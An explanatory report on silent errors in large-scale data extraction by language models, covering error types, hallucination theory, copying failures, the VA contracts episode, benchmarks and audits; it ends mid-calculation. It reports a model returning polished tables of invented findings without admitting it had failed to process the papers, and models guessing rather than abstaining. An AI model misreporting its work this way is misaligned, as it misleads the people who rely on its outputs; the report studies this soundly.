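# Silent errors in large-scale data extraction by language models

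## What an extraction pipeline does and when an error is silent

Data extraction turns documents written for people into database records. A company with a hundred thousand supply contracts, for example, may want a table of each contract's supplier, price and end date. Clerks used to type such tables, or programmers wrote rules for every document layout. Many organisations now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can extract the requested facts from documents in almost any wording.

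Language models are attractive for data extraction because they are fast. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected published experiments on cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts by firing powder at a surface. Extracting the data from one article took 91 minutes on average by hand and 2.4 minutes with a language model. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extend a solar-cell database that had not been updated since 2021, adding 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications.

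Most values in such databases are right. A small share are wrong, even when the instructions forbid the model from inventing anything, and the wrong values look just like the right ones.

### One contract, step by step

An extraction pipeline is software that passes many documents to a language model and stores the values the model returns as structured records. A schema lists the fields that each record must have, along with each field's type and allowed values. A cell is one field of one record, and is the unit for counting errors.

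In an invented contract, Harrow Foods buys cardboard boxes from Lindqvist Packaging. The contract arrives as a PDF, which the pipeline first converts to text. This step already loses information. Price and colleagues used a converter that keeps tables and headings in place, but it lost results that an article gave only in a graph, so the model could not return them.

The pipeline then puts the text into a prompt with the schema and instructions, which typically include a line such as "return null if the contract does not state the value" (null marks an empty cell in a database). The model answers in JSON, a notation that pairs each field name with a value. Ordinary code parses the JSON into separate fields and validates them against the schema, checking, for example, that all the fields are there and that the price is a number. If either step fails, the pipeline repeats the request with the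 error message attached. Shabih and colleagues allow up to three retries. A record that passes goes to the database.

Some pipelines also use constrained decoding. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema, so a price field can receive only a number. This prevents many formatting faults, but *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives two reasons to keep the validation step. Implementations differ in which schema rules they support, and the standard schema language cannot express rules that compare one field with another. Constrained decoding also cannot ensure that the number in the price field is correct.

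Here are five of the cells that might come back for the Harrow contract.

| Field | In the contract | Cell returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Lindqvist Packaging | Lindqvist Packaging | Correct |
| First-year price (EUR) | 480,000 in year one, 510,000 from year two | 510000 | Misreading |
| Late-delivery penalty (% per week) | No such clause | 1.0 | Fabrication |
| Notice period (days) | Ninety days, in clause 14 | null | Omission |
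| Governing law | No such clause | null | Correct abstention |

A misreading is a value that is based on text in the source but is wrong for the field. For example, the contract does contain the figure of 510,000 euros, but for a different year. A fabrication is a value that nothing in the source supports, such as the penalty of one per cent a week. That is an ordinary rate, so someone reading the table would probably not question it. An omission is an empty cell for a value that the source states.

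Abstention is a model's choice to return null, or "insufficient evidence", instead of a value, so it is a behavior rather than a kind of error. Abstaining is correct for governing law, but for the notice period it would be a mistake and cause an omission. An omission can also occur without any choice by the model, for instance if the page with clause 14 was lost when the PDF was converted to text. In the finished table, the correct null for governing law and the mistaken null for the notice period look identical.

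Models tend to fill a cell even when they are unsure of the value. The University of Maryland course notes *Correct and consistent extraction* describe models as "generally reluctant" to admit ignorance when extracting data, and report little success with asking for an "NA" when the model has no confident answer. A schema that doesn't allow nulls makes the problem worse because the model has to put a value in every cell.

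### Loud failures and silent errors

All three wrong cells in the table would pass validation because the price is a number, the penalty is a plausible percentage, and the schema permits an empty notice period. A silent error is a wrong cell that passes every check the pipeline runs, so whether an error is silent depends on the checks. A pipeline that searched the contract for each value would probably catch the penalty, but it would accept the 510,000 because that number appears in the contract.

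Loud failures stop the pipeline or trigger a retry, and they can be very common. Verma ran a three-step pipeline on questions from two public datasets, using nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed validation. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounted for 878 of those failures. The most common fault was trivial. The model had wrapped its JSON in code-block markers, and the parser rejected the whole answer. Retries fixed nearly all the failures, and 948 of 973 runs finished.

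That figure is reassuring about format, but Verma did not test whether the values were correct. A loud failure does not always involve a wrong value. One model, asked for an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address, returned "888_7th_avenue". This was faithful to the name, but it failed validation because the schema required identifiers to begin with a letter.

HUGO-CS, the cold-spray dataset, provides an example of loud errors. Price and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini over 3,347 articles with a schema that grew to 144 fields. For 37 articles the output was unreadable. Some answers had misplaced braces, some broke off at the length limit, and others began with a polite phrase and contained no data. These failures were concentrated in the longest answers, which had the most experiments to report, so discarding them would have removed some of the dataset's richest sources.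 People labelled the 37 articles by hand and recovered 261 experiments.

Other outputs were readable but had the wrong fields. For example, the model wrote "Laser_PWR_Value" where the schema had "Laser_Power_Value". Code that matched similar names repaired the outputs for 36 articles, and another 40 went to human labellers.

A dropped field is harder to interpret. Price and colleagues note that either the article never mentioned the attribute and the model left the field out instead of returning it empty, or the article reported the value and the model missed it. They let code fill the gap only when the model had already recorded that an optional process did not take place and had then left out the settings for that process. This caution seems right. Filling every missing field with null would let more records pass validation, but partly by turning validation failures into silent omissions.

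The silent errors in HUGO-CS were found in other ways, sometimes by luck. In one article, the researchers had pulled apart samples that still contained the base metal, with a sprayed coating on either side. The language model recorded the results in the correct format, but as the strength of pure cold-sprayed material. Someone noticed that the numbers looked odd only later, while building a predictive model on the data.

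To estimate how many errors remained, Price and colleagues drew 20 articles at random from those that none of their screens had flagged and labelled them by hand. The model's cells were 94.55% accurate across all fields, but that average includes the many cells that were correctly left empty. Only about 85% of the filled cells were correct. Not all of the rest were false, because the model often put wordy summaries into free-text fields that the human labellers had left blank.

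Results from benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) support the same conclusion. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models whose output fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17 to 31% of the values wrong. *LLMStructBench* (2026) compares models of different sizes from one family, DeepSeek-R1. The small models often left out required fields. The larger ones did not, but the largest still returned at least one wrong value in roughly half of the test runs. These results suggest that a validation log with no errors is a poor indicator of whether the extracted values are correct.

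### A hundred thousand contracts

Suppose the company runs its whole archive of 100,000 contracts through the pipeline, with 25 fields per contract, or 2.5 million cells in total. Suppose also that its residual error rate, the share of cells still wrong after all checks, is 0.5%, including omissions. This is much better than the results above, but it still leaves 12,500 wrong cells.

The share of contracts affected is larger than the share of cells, because each contract has 25 chances to go wrong. If errors are independent of one another, a record is free of them with probability 0.995^25, or about 0.88. The share with at least one error is

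1 − 0.995^25 ≈ 0.118,

so about 12% of the records, nearly 11,800 contracts, contain a wrong cell. Independence is a convenient assumption and probably not quite true. A lost page could empty six cells of the same contract at once, in which case fewer contracts would be affected, but each of them more badly.

Someone would check a table of fifty contracts against the originals and fix it, but nobody does this for 100,000. At three minutes per contract, the check would take 5,000 hours, which is most of the time the pipeline was supposed to save. The reader would also encounter only one wrong cell in every eight contracts on average, which is rare enough for their attention to drift.

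The people and systems that use the table next treat every cell as correct. The finance system budgets 510,000 euros for Harrow's boxes. A search for contracts with ninety days' notice misses this one, and nothing in the results prompts anyone to check it. Somebody bills Lindqvist for a late-delivery penalty that the two companies never agreed to.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Something similar happened in 2025, when the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was reviewing its contracts for possible cancellation. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, wrote a script that used OpenAI models to help with the review. On 6 June that year, ProPublica reported, based on a copy of the code and its results, that the script had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some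 were worth as little as $35,000.

The script first had the model extract details such as the contract number and total value, then used a second request to have it judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica's companion piece, *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts Related to Veterans' Health*, calls the amounts hallucinated, but the causes it describes are mostly misreadings in the sense used here. Sometimes the script supplied an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount, and sometimes the model took an irrelevant number from the page. The correct figures were available in public databases.

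About 1,100 contracts at $34 million each give a recorded total of about $37 billion. Each cell would have looked unremarkable on its own, but counting repeated values in the column would have revealed the problem. This is a reason to hope that simple checks can catch such errors.

One record failed differently, because the second pass labelled the contract "munchable" even though the model had returned "not found" for every field. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. Returning "not found" does little to prevent errors if the next step still bases a decision on the empty record.

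Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them and that no contract ended without human review. The VA described several rounds of review by its own experts. ProPublica found that at least two dozen contracts on the script's list had been cancelled, but it did not show that a wrong dollar value caused any of the cancellations.

Wrong contract values did reach Congress that spring, though the AI script was apparently not the source. According to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), the department reported in May 2025 that it had cancelled contracts worth about $120.9 billion. One was listed at more than $21 billion, but its estimated value was just over $74 million. VA officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees unfamiliar with contracting terms. The episode still shows how long a wrong value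 can stay in an official table, since the inspector general's corrected figures appeared in September 2026, sixteen months later.

People who build and study these pipelines disagree about how to deal with silent errors. Some want to prevent wrong values with better instructions, output formats that allow "not stated", and models trained to abstain. Others prefer to use ordinary code to compare each value with the source and the rest of the record. Those who doubt that code can judge meaning want a second model, or another run of the same one, to check the answers. Still others expect errors to get through whatever the software does, so they want people to review a sample and correct the final statistics for the errors they find.

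## How wrong values arise inside the model and the pipeline

Which of these remedies can work depends on where the wrong values come from. Models make mistakes even when the prompt contains all the information they need, as it does when a model is given the whole Harrow contract and has to return the notice period of ninety days. These mistakes have several largely unrelated causes. Researchers have demonstrated some of them in experiments or traced them through real incidents. Others are plausible, but nobody has tested them on extraction.

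### Errors as misjudged validity

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known general account of how such errors arise. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict the text of a very large corpus. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and answer questions. Kalai and colleagues ask which errors a base model would make even if its corpus contained no false statements.

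They compare generating an answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Take a pile of question-and-answer pairs. Half are correct pairs from the training data, and the other half have a wrong answer picked at random from the plausible ones. A base model can sort this pile because it assigns a probability to every answer. An answer counts as valid if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise. (The threshold is 1 divided by the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has.) The model's error rate when it generates answers then obeys

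err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here err is the share of generated answers that are wrong, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. V_c is the set of valid answers to question c, and E_c is the set of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's answers exceed the threshold and how often the correct answers in the training data do. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

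The inequality follows from two kinds of sorting mistake. When a wrong answer lands above the threshold, the model generates that answer with at least the threshold probability. The other mistake is to sort a correct answer below the threshold, which means the model has given it too little probability. Probabilities add up to one, so most of the missing probability must belong to wrong answers, and the two subtracted terms allow for the exceptions. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can affect only half of the answers being sorted.

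Suppose every question has one valid answer and at least 200 plausible wrong ones, and the model misclassifies 2% of the pile. Then the share of its generated answers that are wrong is at least 2 × 0.02 − 1/200 − δ, or 3.5% minus δ. A yes/no field has only one wrong answer, so the subtracted ratio is 1 and the formula gives no useful lower bound.

The argument is strongest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Extraction mostly avoids this problem because the fact is in the prompt, so the model does not need to have learned Harrow's notice period in advance.

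Another kind of error in the paper does carry over to extraction. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. The prompt contained everything necessary, but DeepSeek-V3 was badly suited to using it, which they call a "poor model" error. Picking the first-year price from a clause with two prices is plausibly a similar case, though Kalai and colleagues did not test extraction.

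A field that the source never mentions, such as Harrow's late-delivery penalty, is an intermediate case. It resembles the birthday case because many percentages are plausible and only null is valid. But unlike a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out, the absence of a penalty clause is something a reader can establish from the contract. If a model judges such absences well, err_iiv is low and the inequality does not make fabrication unavoidable.

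The inequality also applies only to base models, while commercial pipelines use post-trained models. OpenAI's data, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, since a system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never do so. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts, so it applies even less directly to a model reading a document. The theorem explains why fluent models make errors in general, but it does not set a minimum error rate for extraction.

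### Why guessing pays

The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns post-training and bears more directly on empty cells. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even at p = 0.05.

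A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At 90% the expected score is exactly zero, and at 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain.

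Most tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests reward guessing.

Extraction differs a little because null is sometimes the correct answer and earns the point, but scoring without a penalty can still favour a guess. Suppose that, for a badly scanned contract, the model assigns 50% probability to a notice period of thirty days, 20% to sixty days, and 30% to no notice period. Returning "30" has the best expected score, although it will be wrong half the time. With a penalty of 9 points, null would be a much better choice.

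The arithmetic is certain, but Kalai and colleagues infer its effect on today's models from how developers score them. They do not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare how often it abstains. Their explanation does fit the reluctance to return "NA" that the Maryland course notes describe.

### Copying is regeneration

A language model copies a value into a database by regenerating it token by token, because it has no operation for moving characters unchanged as ordinary software does. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and usually chooses one with a high score. The source text raises the score of the correct token without ruling out the others, so the model can still choose a more common word or number. For example, if "thirty days" is far more frequent than "ninety days" in the training data, the model could write "thirty" in place of "ninety" when their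 scores are close.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, took the score of the correct next token at each step and subtracted the score of the highest-scoring alternative. The difference was large for most of the correctly copied tokens, while the errors clustered around zero. One model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" because the correct token scored slightly lower. Models also stopped in the wrong place. One that was asked for the full description of a laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence, and others continued past the end of the passage.

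Zhang and colleagues also changed the scores directly, which gives stronger evidence than the clustering alone. They built a small add-on that corrects close contests and attached it to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The average share of exact copies rose from 51.9% to 70.3%. When they removed the correction but kept the rest of the add-on, accuracy fell back to roughly its original level.

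Their contract task was to find whole clauses in company filings and return them word for word in a JSON-style record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model they tested without special training, got 56% of the outputs exactly right. The other 44% did not necessarily contain a wrong word, because a missing heading or clause number also counted as a failure. Further training on examples of the task raised the share of exact outputs from a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 16% to 96%, which suggests that many of the failures came from not knowing where a clause should begin and end or how to format it.

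In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce strings made of two symbols and to turn comma-separated lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, even though every input was well within the length the models can accept. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. In a separate test with 1,000-token strings built from a short repeating block, the models did worse when the string contained more intact copies of the block.

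Wen and colleagues suggest that copying errors can arise from how the model finds its place in the source. A model can copy by position, fetching the hundredth token of the source to write the hundredth token of the copy. It can also copy by context, finding the place in the source that resembles what it has just written and continuing from there. Copying by context works well unless the same few tokens occur in several places, in which case the model can continue from the wrong one.

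They conjecture that large models use a mixture of both methods. Their evidence comes partly from a small model they trained, whose attention patterns (which show the earlier tokens it draws on at each step) had traces of both. They also prove that a two-layer model can in principle copy by position, so the design of these models does not rule out exact copying. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 uses the same mixture, though its two kinds of failure, with length and with repetition, are what the conjecture would predict.

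In extraction, the danger seems greatest in long lists and tables with many similar rows. Context matching could also contribute to misreadings like the one in the Harrow contract. If "annual price of EUR" appears twice, followed once by 480,000 and once by 510,000, the model could continue with either number. This is a guess, and the model might equally have found the right clause but misinterpreted which year the field referred to.

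Quotations can also be wrong. Many pipelines ask the model to cite the passage that supports each value, and the model has to regenerate that passage too. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) gave 14 open models sentences transcribed from podcasts and spoken monologues and asked them to return the exact phrases that expressed emotion. They then checked whether each phrase occurred in the sentence, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The table compares the results of the three worst models with their scores in an earlier trial where they only had to reproduce a short text unchanged.

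| Model | Texts reproduced exactly when copying was the only task | "Quoted" phrases absent from the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 71.0% | 16.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion) | 100% | 15.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion) | 99.0% | 12.3% |

LLaMA 3.1 copied text perfectly in a separate trial, but when it also had to decide what to quote, about one in seven of its quotations was not in the source. The comparison is imperfect because the copying trial used tidy invented sentences and the main task used irregular real speech. Still, it suggests that a model that can copy perfectly will not necessarily quote accurately. Qwen models had the lowest rates of invented quotations. All of these are open models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

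Rates can be much lower after training for a specific task. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026), models learned to reproduce essays with tags around the parts of each argument. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, altered the text at an average rate of 0.23%, and OPT, another older model, at 0.89%. The newer Llama-3 reached 7.2%, mostly by producing malformed tags and other debris, and less often by replacing words. Malformed tags and debris are more likely to be noticed than a changed word.

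### Learned facts against the document

A document also sometimes contradicts facts the model learned during pretraining. For instance, a company may have moved its headquarters after the training data ended, so its new contract gives a different address from the one the model learned.

Researchers test whether a model follows a passage or its own memory by giving it a passage with a deliberately false answer. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer in 88% of cases on NQ-Swap, a set of 400 such questions, and in 98% on another set, ConflictQA. It assigned a higher probability to the remembered answer in the other 12% and 2%.

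The results vary widely with the design of the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments. In one from 2021, which only swapped one name for another in the passage, models answered from memory 47% of the time. In one from 2024, which used fluent, coherent false passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, models should usually follow a clearly drafted contract over their memory, but memory is more likely to override a fragment of a badly converted table.

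According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), passages influence a model's answers least when the facts change over time or are disputed. These traits predicted a passage's influence better than how well known the fact was. This is a problem for anyone extracting prices, addresses or the names of directors, since these are the facts an updated database is supposed to capture.

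The experiments show that memory can override a source, but how this happens inside the model is less clear. Researchers have looked for attention heads, small components of the network, that promote either the context or the memorised fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Turning off a supposed memory head may therefore not make a model reliably follow its source.

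The model won't have memorised most fields in a private contract, because the contract was never in its training data. But it may have learned what such contracts usually contain. Typical figures, such as a penalty of one per cent a week, might compete with the source in the same way as memorised facts. This is conjecture, because the experiments above tested facts about the world, not typical values.

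### Long inputs and many documents

An organisation with 100,000 contracts will want to save money by putting several into each request. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) give an example of what can go wrong in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a change that reversed the meaning of a claim (such as "fragile" for "robust"), and an absurdity (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

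| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches (7 and 3 papers) | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large test (six batches of 8) | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large test, the model returned tables in exactly the requested format, with page numbers, supposed quotations and an explanation for every item, but did not report that it had failed to process the papers. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appeared in none of the papers. For one paper with the planted phrase "volcano dance", the model reported "disco dance". It had apparently inferred what kind of answer the researchers wanted and generated similar phrases.

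Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to scale, but batch size alone is unlikely to explain it. Each batch in the large test held eight papers, one more than the small batch of seven, in which the model had found 15 of 21 errors. They acknowledge that the model, which had to fetch the papers from web addresses, may have failed to retrieve some and invented findings for them. The study covers one model on a free account, with a single run per test, and cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, the model produced well-formed fabrications when it should have reported a failure.

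Evidence on the length of a single text is firmer. Wen and colleagues found that copying gets worse as the input grows, and Parekh and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models used information less accurately when it was in the middle of a long input than at either end. Sampath and colleagues compared single sentences with passages of five. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.67 on single sentences and about 0.41 on the passages, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right phrases and the right number of them. Five sentences is still a short text, though, and untrained human annotators' scores also fell, from 0.46 to 0.30, so part of the decline reflects a harder task.

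Errors on neutral sentences contributed to that drop. Every sentence in the single-sentence test expressed some emotion, but more than 40% of those in the longer passages were neutral, and some models marked phrases in as many as half of the neutral sentences. A longer document has more places where a model should extract nothing, so it has more chances to extract a wrong value. For example, a hundred-page contract contains many percentages that a model could mistake for the late-delivery penalty.

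### Faults outside the model

Some wrong values arise before the model reads anything. The DOGE script, for example, cut off each contract after 10,000 characters, so a better model would still have missed any clause after that point.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such faults. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant built on language models that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to a messaging app. Between April and June 2026, he documented 22 failures during which every automated indicator showed the system as healthy. Although the assistant is not an extraction pipeline, it also collects documents, passes them to models, parses the answers and stores them.

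One incident began with a single malformed character in text collected from the web. It went through the system as follows:

1. The character caused the program to crash while it was writing a request to a model, so the request was cut short.
2. The receiving server rejected the incomplete request and returned an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed the error message to the same channel that carried the model's answers, and the calling script saved it as if it were an answer.
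4. A second model received a collection of these messages with an instruction to find common themes.
5. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the assistant sent this to the user as a routine report.

The source material contained no such crisis. The most important repair was a small change that sent log messages to a separate channel so they could no longer mix with the data. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into believable content. He found four such incidents, though in one an ordinary script produced the misleading output after the model call had failed.

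Wu argues that the models behaved as trained and that the fault lay with the system that fed them polluted input. This seems only partly right, because a model that abstained when given only error messages would have stopped the error at the fourth step. The scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues criticise discourage models from abstaining.

Other incidents produced wrong fields without fabrication. One program identified each part of a model's answer by its line number. Occasionally the model left out a line and every later field moved up by one, so users received messages with a separator where the title should have been. In a database, the same fault would put a correct value in the wrong column, and validation would not catch the error if both columns accepted the same type of value. Matching values to field names, as JSON allows, avoids the problem.

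An empty result can be just as misleading. While Wu was investigating a backup that had failed for 60 days, the operating system blocked his diagnostic tools from reading the disk, so they returned nothing, and his software recorded this as normal. The same error can occur in a document pipeline if its converter returns empty text for both blank pages and files it could not open. When a contract fails to open, the model receives no text, and the resulting row of nulls looks like the result for a contract with no terms.

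The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% were found because a person reading the output thought something looked odd, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. This comparison somewhat overstates how well human readers did relative to the tests, because any fault the tests caught early never became a silent incident and so wasn't counted. The record also covers only one system and omits failures that nobody had noticed by June. Wu and Anthropic's Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

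## How a low error rate is measured

Wu's record includes only the failures that somebody noticed, so it cannot give an error rate. To measure one, somebody has to compare a set of cells, including those that look fine, with the right answers. Researchers do this with benchmarks, in which a model extracts data from documents that have a gold standard, a set of human-made reference answers. An organisation can also audit its own database by drawing cells at random and checking them against the source documents.

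Low error rates are harder to measure than high ones. If one cell in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 100 cells will usually contain one error or none. At that rate, mistakes in the gold standard may also outnumber the model's.

### What benchmarks count

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, on 35 PDFs of loan agreements, company filings, research papers, CVs and sports results. Annotators spent 67.9 hours on the gold standard, which contains 12,867 values.

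The benchmark classifies each field as present if the model's output gives it a value, null if the model explicitly marked it as empty, and missing if the model left it out. If the gold standard is null and the model returns a value, as with Harrow's late-delivery penalty, the benchmark records a hallucination. If the gold standard has a value and the field is missing, it records an omission. The null for Harrow's notice period is also an omission as this report uses the term, but the separate state shows that the model marked the field as empty rather than leaving it out.

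The states do not show where a wrong value came from. A penalty of one per cent could be a fabrication, or it could be a misreading that the model copied from an unrelated clause on late payment. Somebody has to read the contract to find out which.

In ExtractBench, none of the six models produced valid output for any of the seven company filings, whose schema has 369 fields. In 39 of the 42 attempts, the model returned either nothing or JSON with a stray comma. Any parser would catch these failures, and ordinary code could probably remove the commas. The 0% result therefore shows that the models could not produce a valid record of this size in a single output, but it does not measure how many of the values would have been correct.

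The sports results had the opposite problem. 90% of the outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Much of this failure rate comes from the scoring rather than from silent errors. Ferguson and colleagues point out that the benchmark penalises differences in the structure of the nested athlete records even when most of the individual values are right.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* measures silent errors better because it compares each value separately. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of the values right for ordinary text, 67.2% for scanned or complex pages and 23.7% for recorded meetings. Every model received the pages and meetings as text, so the models' image or audio processing cannot explain the drop. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON for 99.97% of the ordinary texts, but got every value right in only about 49% of them. In a typical error, a meeting discussed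 a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", but one model returned "25 to 35".

*LLMStructBench*, which uses 995 synthetic office emails, shows that a pipeline's output can become better formatted without becoming more accurate. Across all the models, enforcing the schema during generation, as well as describing it in the prompt, cut unusable answers from 1,597 to 18 but raised mistakes, mostly wrong values, from 14,171 to 20,652. Some of the rise is an artefact, since an unusable answer has no values to count. But completely correct answers also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, so this cannot explain the whole rise.

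The same benchmark shows how partial credit can make an error rate look too low. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.96 out of 1 on individual fields and 0.52 on whole emails. It returned at least one wrong value for about 456 of the emails. The benchmark's emails contain 6.4 values each on average, so at least 7% of all values were wrong. The field score implies an error rate of only 4% because it includes partial credit for near misses.

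*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) is one of the easier benchmarks, with 1,777 one-page US government forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of the fields exactly right and made no errors on 82.8% of the forms. To create the gold standard, Barzelay and colleagues had a program fill in blank PDF forms with invented names, dates and addresses, so they knew what each box contained without anyone reading it.

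### Why published error rates differ so much

One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took part in two of these benchmarks, and its results vary enormously.

| Documents | Benchmark | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| One-page forms | VAREX | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Structured Output Benchmark | 82.2% |
| Text from scanned or complex pages | Structured Output Benchmark | 55.9% |
| Meeting transcripts | Structured Output Benchmark | 23.7% |

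Much of the difference comes from how difficult the task is. On a form, each value sits next to its label. The Wikipedia questions require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs, and the meeting transcripts are long and have several speakers. Difficulty also varies between fields of the same document. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o filled 81.6% of the cells about the background of 36 medical studies without error, but only 64.4% of those about their outcomes. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test on health-economics papers, AI-assisted extraction got 9% of the patient characteristics and 25% of the costs wrong.

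*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that 5.2% of the model's answers were completely false, and that false answers were more common when the article had not reported the item. A schema with many fields that documents rarely report will therefore tend to produce more errors than one limited to facts that every document contains.

The scoring rule can affect the measured error rate as much as the task does. The Structured Output Benchmark marks "United States" as wrong if the gold standard has "American", marks list items as wrong if they come in a different order, and gives no credit for any value in an answer that breaks the schema. VAREX ignores the order of table rows. In ExtractBench, both Claude models scored zero on the loan agreements because the PDFs exceeded an upload limit, so those scores don't measure how well the models read contracts. Counting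 correctly empty cells raised the average accuracy for Price and colleagues' cold-spray data.

Researchers also choose documents for different purposes. Ferguson and colleagues picked theirs to expose failures rather than sampling at random. A company's archive might contain thousands of contracts based on the same template, and a pipeline that reads one correctly will probably read most of the others correctly.

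In *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues used the model Qwen3 to extract four anatomical descriptions from doctors' notes at a children's hospital in Hangzhou, China. A medical informatics engineer checked 500 randomly selected cases out of 4,526. The average scores for the four fields were 99.6%, 99.18%, 98.94% and 93.43%.

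The engineer gave 0% to any answer that contained something false and partial credit to incomplete ones, so these scores are not quite shares of correct cells. The 99.6% could mean that two of the 500 answers were false, or that four had half the information missing. Only one person reviewed the answers, so nobody measured how often the reviewer was wrong. Still, an error rate near 1% for three of the fields is believable, because the model had the fairly easy task of picking out short descriptions from notes in a familiar style.

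The error rates of 17% in a benchmark and 1% in a hospital can both be accurate. The owner of 100,000 supply contracts has different documents and a different schema from both, so they cannot predict their own error rate from either figure and need an audit to measure it.

### How many cells to check

The simplest audit draws cells at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n independent cells are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

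(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

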